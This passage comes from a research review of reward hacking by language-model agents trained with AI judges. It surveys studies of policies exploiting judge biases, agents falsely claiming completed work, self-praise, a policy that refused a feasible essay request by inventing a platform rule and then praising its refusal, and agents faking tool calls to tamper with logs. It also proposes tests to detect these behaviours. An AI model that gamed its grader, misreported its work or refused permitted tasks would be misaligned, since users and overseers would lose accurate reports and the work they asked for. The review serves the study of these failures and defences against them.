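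A smaller follow-up run shows why both factors matter. The starting policy produced one pattern in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for an exposure of about 4.3. It produced a second pattern in only 0.66% of responses, but the judge accepted it 86% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.5. The policy exploited the first pattern by step 40 and the second by step 50. By step 300, the second had replaced the first.

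How often the policy hits a weakness predicts only which one it exploits first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, another gains an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often. So training can start with a weakness the policy hits often and move on to one that fools the judge more reliably.

Blocking a known pattern may not help for long. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in the original run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

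A judge's ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. A fine-tuned version of one judge had higher balanced accuracy on the policy's own answers than the original, 97.9% against 93.3%. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set and not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. (The two sets also drew on different sources of problems to different degrees, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

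The group comparison in GRPO offers a reason. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

*A* = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. Because accepted responses were rarer on hard problems, each had a larger advantage, about 1.9 compared with 0.7 on easy problems. An undeserved reward therefore changed the policy much more on a hard problem.

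These results come from one small policy that had been deliberately trained on the patterns. Three control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three policies. Haosen Wang's policies exploited the judge without such training, probably because small models already write many fluent wrong solutions.

### What exposure implies for false claims of success

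Agents also produce false claims of success without special training. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 10% of its rollouts, falsely claims success in 36% of the rest, as in Advani's customer-service corpus, and faces a judge that passes 24% of those claims, the rate in Advani's rewriting experiment. With 256 rollouts per training step, the exposure is

256 × 0.9 × 0.36 × 0.24 ≈ 20

The lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs was 1.92. Applying that threshold here is an extrapolation, because it comes from short mathematics answers, planted patterns and one set of training settings. Still, the calculation suggests that a false claim could be rewarded often enough for an agent to find it quickly during training. The acceptance rate is a guess for any particular judge, but *OSReward* (2026) reports that false success was the dominant error across 27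 judges of computer-use agents.

False claims also differ from the mathematics patterns in what they replace. An empty answer replaces an attempt to solve the problem, so GRPO reinforces it on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. When an agent writes its closing message, the work has already succeeded or failed. After a failure, a false claim replaces only an admission, so it only has to pass the judge more often than the admission would.

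The agent would learn to end failures with false claims of success on easy tasks too, though more slowly than on hard ones. If it succeeded half the time, episodes with false claims would score below average, and training would discourage the failed work in them. But episodes in which it admitted failure would score even lower, so training would still favor false claims over admissions.

### Planted preferences and self-praise

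The size of a judge's bias is usually unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of known size. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features in each setting were particular words, a particular format, a warm tone of blessing, and explicit self-praise.

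The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers suggest that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Training step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 301 |
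| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on each benchmark. After training without a planted bias, the model scored 33.3 on an instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on the health benchmark. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 23.7 and 36.1, below the untrained model's 31.7 and 42.8.

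Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the late start by looking at which answers contained each feature early in training. In the instruction-following run, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in the rest. Ordinary training towards good answers therefore did little to spread self-praise, and may have suppressed it. The blessings and particular words, which policies exploited sooner, were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only six runs and the features differ in other ways.

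If it holds for agents, they should learn to claim success much sooner than the models learned self-praise, because an agent that has finished a task normally says so. If 90% of successful episodes and 36% of failures contain such a claim, the odds of a claim are 16 times as high among the successes. Rewarding real successes would also make claims of success more common, and the agent would only have to extend the habit to its failures.

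Models have also learned to praise their own output when no one had deliberately added a bonus for it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to predict what a terminal, phone or website would return after an agent's action. A judge scored the predictions on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to add remarks that an operation had succeeded and that all its details were correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. These additions raised its scores without making the predictions more faithful.

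To reduce the model's self-praise, the Qwen Team gave an exact check 10% of the weight in the combined reward, had the judge score predictable content by exact match, and removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the output. They don't report how common the self-praise was or how much each measure reduced it. The model was simulating environments rather than carrying out tasks, so its remarks weren't closing messages, though they resembled an agent's unsupported claim that everything had worked.

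*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a similar project, in which a 235-billion-parameter judge gave high scores to a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions even though they showed no real understanding of the environment. A judge much larger than the policy can therefore still make this kind of error.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score, which might make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason first with judges that score immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the finished policies.

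The immediate judges led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies eventually received nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the larger model fell. Larger judges generally delayed this decline, but neither they nor rubrics written by the larger model prevented it. Yet before policy training began, the 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed with the larger model almost as closely as the best reasoning judge had (0.88 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

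Policies trained with the reasoning judges also scored highly with the larger model, but at least one had learned to deceive it. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, a policy trained from Llama 3.1 refused, claiming that platform rules forbade such writing. It then marked the response as finished, added an assessment that praised the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers read more than 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout.

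The same policy also fooled a judge that was not used in its training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Policies trained from two other models did not reach that level. Liu, Yu and colleagues also rewrote the larger model's prompt to warn against the strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

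This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a policy learn an ending that works on judges, since much of the text after the refusal serves only to defend it. It also suggests that agents might learn endings other than false success, such as declaring a feasible task forbidden and then saying they were right to stop. But these were single responses that combined several tricks, and the study didn't measure the effect of the self-assessment alone.

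The reasoning judges may have transferred the larger model's blind spots to the policies. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without examples of the larger model's reasoning, the resulting policies showed the usual reward hacking and no longer scored well when the larger model evaluated them. Training a judge to imitate the evaluator more closely can therefore raise the policies' scores without improving their work.

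*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gains under weak judges of medical and scientific answers did not carry over to a stronger panel of models. Stronger judges substantially reduced this exploitation, but even with them, answers became more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Many rubric criteria are met if an answer contains a particular item, so a policy can satisfy them by adding material. A closing message could likewise mention every required step even if the agent had not carried out all of them.

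### Agents that operate phones and computers

Long episodes with a judge as the only source of reward are rarer in this literature. Wang, Gu and colleagues, who built MobileJudgeBench, also trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with each of four rewards. One came from AndroidWorld's built-in program, which inspects the state of the phone. The other three came from judges that used the same prompt but different models. Episodes lasted up to 20 steps. The researchers evaluated every trained agent with a separate run of the built-in program.

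| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The table gives the best result for each reward at any point in training. More accurate judges produced better agents, but the built-in program's advantage is partly due to its use as both the reward and the test. An agent trained on it could also learn its errors and benefit from them in the evaluation.

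GPT-5.2 and Qwen matched human judgments equally often but made different mistakes. About 6% of the episodes that GPT-5.2 passed had actually failed, compared with 20% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its peak, which would make sense if undeserved passes harm training more than missed successes. By the last training step, though, the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also suggests only one training run per reward, so chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points.

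The runs provide little evidence about late weighting. The judge saw screenshots from the whole episode and was prompted to recognize success partway through and to credit corrected mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues had found last-frame anchoring in other judging methods, but they didn't compare those methods in training. They also didn't measure whether the agents' early or late steps had improved.

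Agents trained with a judge can also outperform agents trained with rules. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to operate a browser, presentation software and an operating system. Their judge summarizes each step, then looks for decisive evidence in one screenshot at a time. On new tasks, agents trained with the judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often (standard error 1.15) than agents trained with the benchmark's own rules, averaged over both models and all three kinds of software. The same rules measured success, which if anything favoured the rule-trained agents.

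The rule-trained agents had done better on the training tasks, so they may have learned more that was specific to those tasks. Two other judges each roughly matched or slightly beat the rules with one of the two models and fell several points short with the other.

SeekJudge's reward gives earlier steps explicit weight by adding twice the average step score to a score for the whole trajectory. In a 20-step episode, a mistake at step 2 lowers the step average as much as an equally serious one at step 19. The trajectory score can still depend on the ending, and GRPO still gives every step the same advantage. But a better final message can offset a low score for an early step only if it raises other scores. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of this feature from those of the judge's other strengths.

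### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases described so far, a policy had to produce a behaviour by chance before training could reinforce it. A capable model might instead infer what the grader is likely to reward and act accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and had no safety training.

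Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred completing the task. In a later coding task, each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. If the copies were only following their instructions, what they had learned about the grader should have made little difference.

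A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so the documents changed its behavior mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty. The checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader also grew during training on several other coding tests.

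None of these tests measured closing messages, and the growth comes from one line of models. But the results limit what exposure can predict. A false report has low exposure if the model almost never writes it at the start of training, yet a model that suspects its grader can't check the work could start writing such reports deliberately. Conversely, a model that believes its grader compares the report with the log may report more honestly, even in episodes where the grader would have missed a lie.

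### The experiment that is missing

In published training runs, no one seems to have varied how much weight a judge gives to late steps and then measured the agent's early and late work. Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the size of their planted bonuses, but they trained on single answers. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) measures quality by position. Its policy proposes a series of concepts for solving a problem and receives one reward for the series. Attempts based on the first concept succeeded 1.3% of the time, those based on the fifth 2.7%, and the others about 2%. But that reward depended on correct solutions, not a judge's opinion, and no closing message could influence it.

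A direct test could use the refund desk, where programs can check each required stage. The same judge would read every log and give two ratings, *E* for the work before the reply and *C* for the closing message. The reward would then be

*R* = (1 − *w*)*E* + *wC*

Two groups of agents would start from the same weights and receive the same tasks, but one would train with *w* at 0.2 and the other with *w* at 0.8. Because the ratings come from the same judge with the same prompt, differences in knowledge or general strictness could not explain the result.

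Two more groups would help interpret the results. One would train on verified outcomes, to establish how much the agent can learn from an accurate reward. The other would keep *w* at 0.8 but replace *C* with random numbers that have the same spread. Its reward would contain as little information about early work as the late-weighted reward does, but would give the agent no incentive to improve the ending. If early work suffered as much in this group as in the late-weighted group, the cause would be the weak signal about early steps rather than the pursuit of better endings.

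Separate programs would measure how often agents verified the customer, read the right policy, checked eligibility and refunded the correct amount. They should record results by stage of the task, because training can change the number of steps in an episode. They would also compare each closing message with the log and the final database to count overclaims and false successes. Repeating the measurements throughout training would show whether agents got permanently worse at the early stages or just took longer to learn them.

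The tasks should include easy and hard requests, and early mistakes that do and don't affect the outcome. If late weighting works as the theory predicts, agents trained with *w* at 0.8 should skip the eligibility check more often when skipping it leaves the reply unchanged. They should be less likely to look up the wrong order, since that mistake tends to spoil the ending too. Experimenters could also attach the trained agents' closing messages to logs from before training and rescore them to measure how much of the reward came from the wording alone.

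Such a test looks feasible. Wang, Gu and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours for each of their rewards, so four groups of three runs would take roughly 1,200 GPU-hours if each run used the same amount. If agents in the two main groups were equally careful in their early work and differed only in their closing messages, late weighting would mainly be a problem for the people who rely on those messages. If the late-weighted group also skipped more checks, better reports would not be enough to fix the problem.

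## Agents in use: final reports compared with what the logs show

Agents already on the market were trained with reinforcement learning, and researchers can compare their final reports with their logs to measure how often the reports mislead users. Finding out why the reports are misleading is harder, because developers publish little about the judges and rewards they use in training.

### File reviews that stopped short

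Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five file reviews. The agents audited the security of a billing service, reviewed an infrastructure configuration, decided whether a payments service was ready for release, vetted 240 mathematical proofs, and turned a software team's backlog into a plan. Each review had at least 100 files, and the backlog had 519. The agent had to deliver a one-page brief and report how it had scoped its work. Nobody had sabotaged the tools, and the files fit in the context windows of all the proprietary models, so those models could have read everything.

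A program measured coverage by searching the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as read if at least one such line appeared, but not if only its name appeared in a directory listing. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the brief and the closing message with the list of unread files.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, they misled the user, either by falsely claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not disclosing that they had left files unread (27.5%). Only the false claims are overclaims as defined here, because an omission does not contradict the log.

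In the table, the last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Software | Read part of every file | False claim of full review | Gap undisclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
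| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Codex | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Codex | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

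The share of incomplete runs that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. (Gemini's figures cover only the proofs and the backlog, because it refused the other three tasks.)

How agents misled the user seems to depend partly on the software around the model. The seven models in Claude Code left the gap undisclosed in at most 22% of their incomplete runs, compared with 30% to 66% for the five models in other software. Four of those seven models come from developers other than Anthropic, so the pattern isn't just a trait of Claude. Claude Code's instructions may encourage agents to state what they covered. Comparisons between developers therefore mix the effects of training and software.

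The rates also come from unusually demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

### Defects hidden behind a claim of completion

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't.

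Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read part of every file. These claims often hid a significant gap in the review. Agents that didn't mention such a gap missed 42.0%, and agents that admitted one missed the most, 76.8%.

Runs with false claims found about 42% of the defects, and runs with admissions found about 23%. If a program rewarded each run only for the defects it found and ignored the agent's claims about its coverage, the reward would be accurate but would still favour the runs with false claims on average. The gap might shrink or reverse within a single task, where GRPO compares runs, because admissions were especially common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

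### Handing part of the review to subagents

Some agents can launch *subagents*, other agents that each do part of the work and report back. In 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth's group required subagents in half of them and prohibited subagents in the rest. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the number of incomplete runs from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600.

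Among the incomplete runs, however, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8% with delegation. The rise was clear for the Claude models, while the GPT models were above 90% in both conditions. Because delegation left far fewer runs incomplete, misleading reports still fell from about 46% to 31% of all runs.

Some of those agents may not have had the information to detect the mismatch between their reports and the logs. If a subagent skips a file and reports that it has finished, the main agent can repeat the claim with no sign that it is false. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

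Agents could have read some of the files they left unread. In the main test, Opus 5 used no subagents and read part of every file in 39% of runs. It did so in 72% of runs when the prompt prohibited subagents and told it to do all the work itself. These were separate batches of runs, but the comparison suggests that a short instruction can make the same model much more thorough.

### Reports in everyday programming

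Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary use through SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They drew 500 sessions at random, selected one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 that clearly described work. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100 of these.

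The study's category of unfaithful claims is broader than overclaims and includes statements that go beyond what the records establish, even if nothing in the records contradicts them. The sample covers developers who chose to log their sessions publicly, so the rate of such claims may differ in private company code.

The researchers classified a different set of claims. Users had challenged all 339 of them, and the agent had then admitted they were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version.

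In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the real program would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. Both agents' tests were genuine, so a judge that looked for evidence of success in the log would have found some.

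The 69.3% figure probably exaggerates the share of unfaithful claims that concern success, because a user who hears that a fix works will usually try it and find out, but may never check an explanation of why the program failed. The two main percentages also cannot be combined to estimate how many reports overstate success, since they come from different samples.

Current models still miss many of these claims even when they have the records. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the preceding logs and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of those the researchers had marked as unfaithful. It flagged 87.0% when used within a system that told it which patterns to check for, although the researchers warn that their labels may share some of that system's errors. A training judge given only the plain question might therefore leave many unfaithful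 claims unpenalized, even if it read the whole log.

### What developers have reported

In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, according to Smyth and colleagues. This is unusually direct evidence about a cause, because OpenAI could examine both the graders and the training. It also fits the experiments of Højmark and colleagues, in which a later checkpoint of o3 acted more on its beliefs about the grader than an earlier one did. But any part of an episode can make an attempt look successful, so the attribution points to weak graders in general, not specifically to graders that give more weight to the end of an episode.

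OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This may be because the reviews were feasible, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped early.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Yet they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's conduct can improve while its reports get worse. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs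 of detecting when it was being evaluated. Its test results may therefore be a poorer guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Developers now routinely test for false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. Smyth's group note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include measurements of false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

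### The argument that training favours apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that they try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt argues that poor grading is the main cause. The essay draws mostly on Greenblatt's own work with the two models, often on long, difficult tasks that they did unsupervised.

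In one example, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code so that its operations could stop partway through. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't implement any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent presented the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the agent answered that it hadn't.

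The agents tended to skip parts of tasks that were difficult, easy to get wrong and hard to check with a program. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that graders penalized visible failures more reliably than missing work. A grader may detect a failed attempt but miss a part that the agent skipped without mentioning it. Training would then reinforce skipping work and not reporting it, and the agent would keep doing both when working for users.

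Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers supports part of this argument. Runs in which the agent cheated and exaggerated its results accomplished less but looked better to the reviewers, who often missed the cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for. If training judges are as easy to persuade, they would reward the same runs.

The essay presents this explanation as a guess and acknowledges that many of the examples could reflect lack of ability. The examples also come largely from one person's unusually demanding use of two models. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context (the limited amount of text it can work with at once), and Greenblatt also suggests that training may have penalized long episodes or cut off those that exceeded the limit. Such a penalty would teach an agent to stop early even if the judge weighted every step correctly, but it wouldn't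 explain why the agent then claimed to have finished.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

If agents were rewarded for convincing endings, training records should contain false claims of completion that scored higher than admissions of failure on the same tasks. False claims should have become more common during training, mainly on tasks where the judge couldn't check them. Giving the judge a way to check them should have prevented much of the increase.

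An agent that has learned what its grader looks at might also behave differently when it expects someone to read the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme case from an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs tried ways to tamper with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. The case shows that agents can act on what they expect a scorer to examine, although it concerns logs rather than closing messages.

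Another possibility is that the training tasks were short enough for agents to finish every time, so all their claims of completion were true. An agent that had learned to end every episode with such a claim would then have scored as well as one that made it only after finishing. The two would behave differently only later, on longer or more tedious work. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. If this explanation is right, the training records should contain almost no false claims, and a more accurate judge would not have helped. The remedy would be to add tasks that agents often leave unfinished and to score their reports on those tasks for honesty.

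Rewards based only on the outcome leave a similar gap, even when agents fail often. After a failure, an agent scores zero whether it admits the failure or falsely claims success, so the habit of claiming success can spread from successful episodes to failed ones without any judge rewarding a false claim.

Reinforcement learning may also have had little to do with agents' false claims of a complete review. An agent can lose track of what it has read, or trust a subagent that skipped a file. If such errors were the cause, agents should also sometimes deny having read files that they did read, and the false claims should be most common when only a few files are missing. The claims could also come from imitation. Models first learn to write from human text, where a report usually follows finished work. A model that copied this pattern would confidently claim completion even before reinforcement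 learning, and the claims wouldn't become much more common during it.

Losing track is a poor explanation for most of the OverclaimBench results. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Greenblatt also found that agents usually admitted at once that they hadn't followed all their instructions when asked, so the information was available to them. (A pointed question can itself suggest that something is wrong. Greenblatt once asked an agent to look for issues, and it repeatedly asked where the issue was, although there was none.)

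Other false statements look more like honest mistakes. In a follow-up to the proof review, Smyth's group gave a model only the file with the defect and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form. It also said that every step had a justification, although one step, the faulty one, had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and didn't check the version in front of it.

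An easy further test would be to count errors in the opposite direction, where an agent reads every file but claims to have skipped some. OverclaimBench can't currently do this because it puts every run with complete coverage into a single category, whatever the agent reported. If such reports were nearly as common as false claims of completeness, ordinary error would become a much better explanation.

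### Why the reports cannot identify the judge

Data on agents' reports can favour one explanation over another only to the extent that the explanations predict different reports. Suppose someone initially considers three causes of misleading reports equally likely: a reward for convincing endings, training that never distinguished doing a task from claiming to have done it, and ordinary error or imitation. They think a result like OverclaimBench's has a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation, 0.8 under the second and 0.6 under the third. After seeing the result, they should assign the causes probabilities of 39%, 35% and 26%. These starting numbers are invented, but the evidence will be similarly weak whenever every explanation makes misleading reports likely.

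Proof that training had rewarded false claims wouldn't show that the judge gave extra weight to the last steps. A judge that saw only the closing message could also reward them, as could one that believed such claims wherever they appeared in the log, or a human rater who preferred confident answers. Reducing the weight of the last steps would do little to correct a judge that believes an unsupported claim at step 3.

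Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the cause either. OpenAI may have changed the training data, tasks and graders between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and any of these changes could have increased the omissions. The added Codex instructions also changed the reports without any new training.

Developers have better evidence in their training records if they keep rollouts from several stages of training along with the judge's scores. They could then check whether false claims scored higher than admissions on the same task before false claims became more common. They could also rescore the same rollouts with only the endings changed to measure how much the endings affected the scores.

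## Detecting ending-optimized policies in training data

A developer who suspects that training has favoured good endings over good work can look for evidence in the training data. The judge and the policy need separate checks, because a judge may give extra weight to the last steps before any policy has learned to exploit it. Even when the judge gives those steps no special weight, a policy trained on its scores can learn to report false success.

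### What the data contain

The most useful records are rollouts from several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in training), together with the judge's scores. A GRPO group includes both low- and high-scoring rollouts, so a developer can see which behaviours the judge scored higher and, by comparing checkpoints, how the mix of behaviours changed during training.

Some developers instead train on preference pairs, each containing two trajectories for the same task and a label for the one the judge preferred. These pairs provide plenty of information about the judge, but little about how the policy changed unless the developer also recorded which checkpoint produced each trajectory.

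Other developers keep only the trajectories that a judge passed and fine-tune a model on them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 trajectories succeed, and 216 of the 600 failures (36%, as in Advani's customer-service corpus) claim success. If the judge passes 90% of the real successes, 24% of the false ones and none of the trajectories that admit failure, the fine-tuning set contains 360 successes and 52 false successes. About one example in eight then teaches the model to report work it hasn't done. If the developer has deleted the rejected trajectories, nobody can find out how many honest admissions the judge rejected.

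These records include the verified outcome only if someone saved it, and it can be hard to reconstruct later. Yang and colleagues, for example, couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected from coding agents' reports, because the records didn't show the state of the work. Developers should therefore save the final database or files with each rollout.

### The procedure

The judge comes first, because a rising score means little until the developer knows what the judge rewards.

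| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Exchange closing messages between rollouts of one task | Proposed; researchers have tested rewritten closings |
| 2. Move an error that does equal damage wherever it occurs | Proposed |
| 3. Remove single steps | Tested with scripted faults on a simulated support desk |
| 4. Estimate the weight of each position | Tested for qualities of short answers; proposed for positions |
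| 5. Compare judged scores with verified outcomes during training | Tested on short mathematics answers |
| 6. Track the quality of early steps | Proposed |
| 7. Track the length, certainty and other features of closings | Tested on code; proposed for agents' reports |
| 8. Check claims in the closing against tool records | Tested on coding agents' reports |
| 9. Use a classifier to choose episodes for review | Tested on customer-service episodes |

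### Exchanging closing messages

Take two rollouts of the headphones request. In one, the agent refunded the right amount and said so. In the other, it never issued the refund and admitted this. The developer exchanges their closing messages and has the judge score all four combinations on whether the task succeeded. The scores might look like this:

| Work in the log | Closing claims success | Closing admits failure |
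|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No refund | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Changing the closing moves these invented scores by 0.4 on average, and changing the work moves them by 0.3. The closing shouldn't affect a score of task success. Both messages come from the same task and mention the same customer and product, so the judge can't reject a swapped message just because its details belong to another case.

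Another version should reword each message without changing its claims, a control that Advani's rewriting experiment lacked. The developer should also vary what the agent says earlier in the log. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the agent's stated reasoning in 800 web trajectories but not its actions or their results. This raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, and inventing signs of progress had more effect than changing the style.

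Yang and colleagues propose a similar comparison with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. The task score should be identical for all three, while a separate reporting score should be highest for the accurate one. They include the over-hedged report because an agent can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing about what it achieved.

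### Moving errors and removing steps

A direct test for late weighting needs an error that does the same damage at every position. For example, the agent might issue an unauthorised $10 credit either straight after verifying the customer or just before replying. The shop loses $10 either way, no later step depends on the credit, and the closing message stays the same. If the judge deducts more for the late credit, the difference is due to position. Zhu and colleagues moved errors in clinical reasoning, but a late error there could also change the conclusion.

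Removing steps from an episode tests whether the judge notices missing work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a correct trajectory for such tests, including dropping an intermediate step and altering a tool's result, but reports results only for written answers. Deletions need care because removing a redundant lookup may improve the episode, and removing a necessary one may leave a reply that cites a policy the agent never opened. Mohammadi's replayed runs and paired discrimination are a good model for these tests.

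Hiding part of an episode is easier than editing it. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a judge identify the most important step in 70 episodes in which an agent searched for the files relevant to a software issue. The judge scored each step both with all later steps hidden and with the whole episode visible. It chose a later step when it could see the whole episode in 59 episodes, and the same step in 10. The average shift was about half the length of the episode, and two other judges also tended to choose later steps on a subset of 23 episodes.

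The later choices may still have been right, because later steps can reveal what mattered. He et al. tried to measure each step's real effect by replaying episodes from 190 points, with eight continuations at each. After correcting for the number of tests, they could not distinguish any of the 190 effects from chance. Eight continuations may be too few. For a task that succeeds half the time, comparing two actions with eight continuations each gives a standard error of 0.25 on the difference in success rates. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per action. Planting an error whose effect is already known avoids the need for so many continuations.

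### Estimating the weight of each position

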